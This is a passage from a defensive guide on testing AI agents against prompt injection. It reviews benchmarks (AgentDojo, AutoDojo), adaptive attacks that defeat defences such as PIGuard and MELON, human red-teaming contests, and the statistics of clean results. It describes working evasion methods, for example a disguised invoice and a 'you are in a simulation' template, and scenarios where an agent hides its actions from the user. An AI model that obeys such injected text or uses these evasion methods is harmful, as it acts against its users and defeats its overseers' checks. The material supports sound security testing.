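Progent has a language model write the rules, but this gives an attacker another model to fool. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested this weakness with an injection that presented the harmful action as a routine step with prior approval, so that the rule-writing model would allow it. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write the rules. They took the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo categories, paired each task with every attack, and ran the study three times. The table gives the averages, with task completion measured under the standard attack.

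| Tasks | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Adaptive attack success, Progent | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent cut average attack success to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack succeeded less often than the standard one. This is encouraging, because adaptive attacks had beaten most of the published filters and prompt-based defences that researchers tried them on. But the lower success rate probably means that this adaptive attack was weak. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that its politer wording made the agent itself less likely to obey.

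They also acknowledge that they tested only one defence, one small model and one style of attack, and did not try text optimised by computer or an attack that uses only tools the rules already allow. The small differences between their three runs show that the result is repeatable on those tasks, but not that it holds for others. They work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on this approach. Ma and colleagues tested more defences against adaptive attacks and found CaMeL the most effective overall, though it usually reduced usefulness the most.

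In the June test, the protected agent also completed about half as many tasks in Slack and office work, and it needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Shi and colleagues had reported little loss of usefulness when the much stronger GPT-4o wrote the rules, so a builder who chooses a cheap model to write them may see more tasks fail.

The rebuilt channel assistant avoids most of these problems because its policy is very short. The model that reads comments has no tools, and the code accepts a theme, a score and a number. No model writes or changes those rules, so the attack from the June test has no rule-writing model to target.

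### No protection for the truth of a summary

None of these systems checks whether what a model writes is true. CaMeL's developers say they don't try to stop attacks that only change text. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model produce an empty summary. FIDES would deliver that summary to the right person without breaking any of its rules. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that persuade an agent to prefer one valid product over another, like the seller's in Wang and colleagues' shopping experiment.

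FIDES can enforce a stricter rule that bars messages from containing anything derived from untrusted text. That would prevent the empty summary, but also every summary of an email from a stranger.

The rebuilt assistant reduces the problem by making narrower claims, such as that 405 comments mention the sound. This is easier to check than a paragraph about what viewers think, because the owner can open the list and read some of the comments. Reading 20 at random is more reliable than reading the newest 20, since an attacker can easily fill the top of the list. If 200 of 600 comments about the sound were fake, a random 20 would include about 7 fakes on average, and an owner who knows the channel's usual viewers might notice that many.

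## Testing an integration against attackers who adapt

The rebuilt channel assistant is only as safe as the code that enforces its rules, and its draft replies still depend on a model's judgement. A builder can check both by attacking a test copy before release. The copy needs its own account, with invented comments and videos, so that a successful attack harms nobody.

### A test procedure

1. List the forbidden outcomes in a form that software can check. For the channel assistant, an unpublished title must never leave the account, an original reply must never appear without the owner's approval, and the code must never accept anything from the reader except an allowed theme, a score and the right comment number.
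2. Put injections only where outsiders can write, and surround them with ordinary comments.
3. Run the product's normal tasks with and without the injections. Record how often each forbidden outcome occurs and how often the product does its job.
4. Let the attacker, who may be a person or another AI model, see what happened and revise the injection, up to a fixed number of attempts for each outcome.
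5. Save every injection that works. After any change to the model, instructions, tools, filters or content sources, run the saved injections again and let the attacker look for new ones.

If each private video in the test account has an unusual title, the builder can check for leaks by searching every answer and outgoing request for those words. Other outcomes take more care to define. Two people would usually agree on whether a summary contains a message presented as coming from YouTube, but "the summary is misleading" is too vague to test.

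Task success matters because an assistant that refuses every request would get a perfect security score. The builder could sort 200 harmless comments by theme by hand, count how often the reader chooses the same theme, and repeat the count after adding injected comments. Each comment has its own session, so the count should barely change, and a large drop would suggest a bug.

Where an injection appears can matter as much as its wording. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with the same injected text in a tool's output and in the tool's description. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through the output and 74.6% through the description. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% and 6.8%. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, which model was more vulnerable depended on where the text was.

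Most of the 13 models had no large weakness that testing tool outputs alone would miss. Such testing understated the worse of a model's two results by a median of only 1.4 percentage points. But a builder can't tell in advance whether their model is one of the exceptions, so a product that loads other companies' tool descriptions needs tests of both the descriptions and the outputs. The channel assistant's reader has no tools, so its builder can concentrate on testing comments and display names.

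Tests should also vary the text surrounding the injection. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes measuring each injection over a range of conversation histories, because a real attacker doesn't know what the user and the assistant have already discussed.

### AgentDojo and the limits of fixed attacks

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which Kurakin and colleagues call the most popular benchmark of its kind, follows much of this procedure. It simulates four environments: an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill saved in a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The software pairs every task with every goal in the same environment, which made 629 test cases in the first version. It puts the injections in emails, files,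 web pages and other places where an outsider could plausibly write.

After each run, a short program checks what changed, for example whether money left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge as well. They report three figures:

- the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it
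- the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task despite an attack, without harmful side effects
- the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is reached.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo also runs each attacker's goal as if the user had requested it. An agent that can't book a hotel for its user will also fail to book one for an attacker, and that failure isn't evidence of security. Testers should record partial successes for a similar reason. One attacker goal in AgentDojo was to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal details. GPT-4o never did both, but it often did one.

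The standard attack in AgentDojo is a fixed message that another task must be done before the user's. In 2024 it worked on GPT-4o in almost half of the test cases. Kurakin and colleagues report that such fixed attacks had stopped working on the leading models by mid-2025.

A fixed attack can have a low success rate even when the defence is poor. The text may contain a detail that the attacker could easily correct. In 2024, a version that addressed GPT-4o as Claude worked about half as often as one that named no model. The model may also already resist that particular text. Ma and colleagues found that the standard attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, so even a product that did nothing would have looked excellent when tested on that model.

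Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that other researchers could add new attacks, and they warned that it is extremely easy to build a weak defence that stops any single attack.

### Twelve defences against attackers with large budgets

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations attacked 12 published defences. They report attack success rates "above 90% for most", and say the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority. Two of the 12 were defences against jailbreaks rather than prompt injection.

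| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on separate fields for instructions and data | Every case tried |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer answers that ignore injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect injections | Over 90% |
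| PIGuard | Detects injections | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret key | Model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |
| RPO (jailbreaks) | Adds a protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | Trains the model on harmful requests | 100% |

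The researchers mostly used programs that propose an attack, score the result and revise the text. Against MELON, the program added a condition telling the model to ignore the injected instruction if it was only summarising a file. MELON's second run gives the agent only that task, so the agent made no suspicious tool call during that run and the attack passed the check.

They also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, people found a successful attack every time, while the automated search did so 69% of the time. The human figure counts a success by anyone in the group, so it doesn't mean a typical person is better than the program. But it's a good reason for builders to spend some time attacking their own product by hand, even if they also test it automatically.

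These attackers had much more help than a commenter would. They could use large amounts of computing power and, when attacking a detector, could see its confidence score after each attempt. The researchers tested whether each defence could fail but didn't try to measure how hard it was to break. A builder also needs to know what an attacker with little money and no inside information could do.

### An attacker with six revisions

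AutoDojo, a benchmark by Ma and colleagues, adds an automated attacker to AgentDojo and a similar set of tasks. The attacker can write in one or more places that the agent reads, and after each attempt it receives only the number of times the injection worked. It has no information about which defence is active or what the user asked for.

The attacker starts with injections from earlier research. An AI model looks at which ones worked, guesses why the others failed, and writes a new version. It does this six times for each goal. Ma and colleagues tested this attack on ten defences and five main models. The table shows four of the defences on GPT-4o mini, an old and fairly weak model.

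| Defence | Fixed attack | After up to six revisions |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, a detector | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI, a detector | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter, a model that removes instructions from data | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT, which plans the agent's tool calls in advance | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard's failure on one banking task shows how the revised attacks worked. The user asked the agent to pay a bill. In the fixed attack, the bill contained an obvious order to the AI assistant, and PIGuard removed most of it. The revised bill looked like an ordinary invoice with a notice of new payment details and contained no order to the assistant, so PIGuard let it through and the agent paid the attacker.

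PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed, from 89.5% to 54.4% on the much stronger DeepSeek V4 Pro. The fixed attack never succeeded with that model, but the revised attacks worked in 8.2% of cases. Reporting only the fixed attack's success rate would have hidden both problems.

Vague requests made attacks easier. When the user left the choice of action to outside content, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, revised attacks got past PIGuard on GPT-4o mini 54.2% of the time. When the user specified the action and all its details, the rate was 17.3%. The vague group had only four user tasks and 24 test cases, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it makes sense that an agent told to follow a document would have trouble rejecting instructions in it. If a product accepts vague requests such as "deal with my comments", builders should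 test them as well as specific ones such as "summarise my comments".

A short test can be useful. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o mini, the attacker's success rate was 26.0% after two revisions and 30.8% after twelve. Showing the attacker why each attempt had failed and how PIGuard scored it lowered the success rate from 28.0% to 23.4%, because the new texts were better at passing the filter but worse at persuading the agent.

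In a few cases the revised attacks did worse than the fixed one because Ma and colleagues required every new text to differ from the starting texts. A real attacker can reuse the starting texts, so builders should keep the old injections in the test and count an attack as successful if any version works.

### A contest with 464 human attackers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public contest run by Gray Swan, with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen.

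In each scenario, the participant could write in one place that an outsider might control, such as a product review or a message. They could see the earlier conversation and knew which action they had to cause. In most scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to hide what the agent had done.

Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 looks much less secure when results are counted by scenario. About 12,000 attempts broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds (35%), while Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37.

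Successful attacks accumulated at a roughly steady rate against every model, so there was no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Some attacks also worked across many scenarios and models. One participant's template, which told the model it was in a simulation, succeeded with small changes in 21 scenarios and on 9 models.

Dziemian and colleagues later replayed 2,679 successful attacks. Many failed when repeated on the same model, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. Builders should therefore run each injection several times before deciding that it doesn't work.

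The replay also shows that how well an attack works on other models depends on which model it was written for. The 44 attacks in this set written for Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus 4.5. If developers write injections against a cheap model and replay them on a stronger one in their product, the failure of those attacks would be very weak evidence that the product is secure.

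The percentages are a poor forecast of attacks on real products. Participants knew far more about the conversation than most attackers would, and Gray Swan asked vendors to turn off their filters. Most models also ran without extended reasoning. But the contest does show that people could attack every model through ordinary-looking review and message fields.

### Sixteen agents that share their notes

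We no longer learn much about the newest models by replaying the contest's attacks. Recent Gemini models and some Claude models fail less than 1% of the time, according to Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind. In November 2026, they asked whether this meant prompt injection was solved, and built a harder test to find out.

The 100 scenarios use 249 invented tools in 53 subject areas. The attacker's harmless goal always comes from a different area than the user's request, such as a blood pressure reading when the user asked for tutoring. The injection is in the result of the agent's last tool call. An attack succeeds only if the agent calls the right tool with almost exactly the right details.

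The attacker is eight teams of two AI agents. Each team starts with a strategy, usually from the library built against an older Gemini. Each agent can test 20 injections, for a total of 320. The agents post notes for their teammates, read summaries from other teams and see the best attempts so far. The search ends as soon as one injection succeeds.

The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which the attack succeeded. The first four result columns allow 150 attempts by different attacking models, and the last allows all 320.

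| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacks | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks | Gemini 4 Argon attacks | Gemini 4 Argon, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83 | 87 | 89 | 97 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21 | 18 | 30 | 69 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24 | 23 | 27 | 66 | 90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 34 |
| Kimi K3 | 91 | 91 | 93 | 95 | 99 |
| GLM-5.3 | 92 | 93 | 93 | 99 | 99 |
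| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94 | 93 | 97 | 99 | 99 |

The number of attempts mattered most for the strongest target. More than half of the successful attacks on Gemini 4 Argon came after the 150th attempt, while almost all of those on the open models came earlier. A short test can therefore make a strong model look safer than it is, though it may be enough to reject a weak one.

Attackers also improved by learning from earlier scenarios. With a fixed library of strategies, Gemini 4 Argon broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 66% of scenarios within 150 attempts. When it started with an empty library and added each new success, the rate rose to 95%. A criminal who attacks many users of the same plugin could learn the same way.

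Attacks can succeed without the best attacker. In separate runs, the open models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each broke Gemini 4 Argon in about 3% of scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash had no successes against Gemini 4 Argon in the table, but it succeeded in 8% of scenarios when it could read the target's private reasoning. Testers should have access to that reasoning if possible, but the product should hide it from potential attackers.

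These results are compatible with the scores below 1%. People wrote the contest's attacks for older models, so replaying them on a new model is another fixed test. The replay also measures the share of attacks that work, while Kurakin and colleagues measured the share of scenarios in which any of up to 320 attempts worked. Their test is much more informative for a builder worried about a determined attacker.

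### Do harmless goals overstate the danger?

A real attacker would have little reason to record a stranger's blood pressure, and a model that follows this harmless instruction might still refuse to send money or reveal a password. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing an authentication code. The 34% figure for Gemini 4 Argon therefore probably overstates how often the same attacker could steal a password.

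Kurakin and colleagues reply that harmless steps can add up to a harmful act. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine, but together they amount to ransomware. This is plausible, but they didn't test any such sequence. If an attacker needed three separate injections and each had an independent 34% chance of working, all three would work only about 4% of the time. The true chance could be higher, since a method that works once may work again.

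An unrelated goal could also make the attack harder, since a request about blood pressure looks odd during a tutoring session. An attacker who can choose the goal will often pick one close to the agent's current task, as Gray Swan's scenarios did.

The Gemini models in the main test also ran without Google's usual filters and other defences. Kurakin and colleagues did one smaller comparison with those defences on, in which GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios. It succeeded in 6 (7.5%) within 25 attempts, while an existing public attack succeeded in 2.

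In the harmless-goal test, GLM-5.3 had broken the same model in about 89% of scenarios. The difference can't be attributed entirely to Google's outer defences, because the smaller comparison also used malicious goals and allowed 25 attempts instead of 150. Running the same scenarios with harmless and malicious goals, and with the defences on and off, would separate these effects.

Harmless-looking requests also threaten the channel assistant's draft replies, but the percentages come from agents with many tools, so the builder can't use them to estimate how often a comment would distort a reply.

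### What a clean result can show

If the builder runs 300 attacks and none succeeds, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 1%. This assumes that the trials are independent and that each has the same chance *p* of success. The probability of no successes is then (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>, which equals 5% when *p* ≈ 1%. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a success.

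At a 1% success rate, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Even the channel's 60 injections a year would have about a 45% chance of at least one success. So 300 clean trials can't rule out a rate that would matter in practice.

Real attempts are not independent, which usually makes a clean result weaker evidence. If the builder's 300 trials were 30 injections run 10 times each, the repeats might add little. In the extreme case where each injection always works or always fails, the builder effectively has only 30 trials, and the upper limit is about 9.5%. Trying many different injections a few times each is better than running a handful hundreds of times.

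Attackers also learn between attempts. Attacking agents succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34% within 320. If every attempt in every scenario had the same independent chance of success, the second figure would have been about 26%. The gap suggests that the agents' later attempts were better than their early ones, though with 100 scenarios some of the gap could be chance.

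The larger problem is that the builder's injections aren't a random sample of what attackers will write. An attacker looks for one wording that works, and a confidence interval can't account for wordings the builder never thought of. *The Attacker Moves Second* says an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". The builder should therefore report, along with the success rate, the number of different injections, who or what wrote them, and how many attempts were allowed for each.

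A test result also stops being valid when the product changes. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the attacker, attacks succeeded in 87% of scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash but only 18% against Gemini 3.7 Flash. Switching from the newer model to the older one, perhaps to save money, could therefore remove most of a product's protection without any change to its code. The builder should record the exact model version and, if the supplier allows it, prevent automatic updates.

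New attacks are a reason to retest even when the product hasn't changed. Google has specialist teams simulate attacks on Gemini in Workspace and keeps a catalogue of new attack methods from inside and outside the company. A small plugin maker can't match that, but it can rerun its saved injections automatically before each release and have someone spend a day every few months trying new ones.
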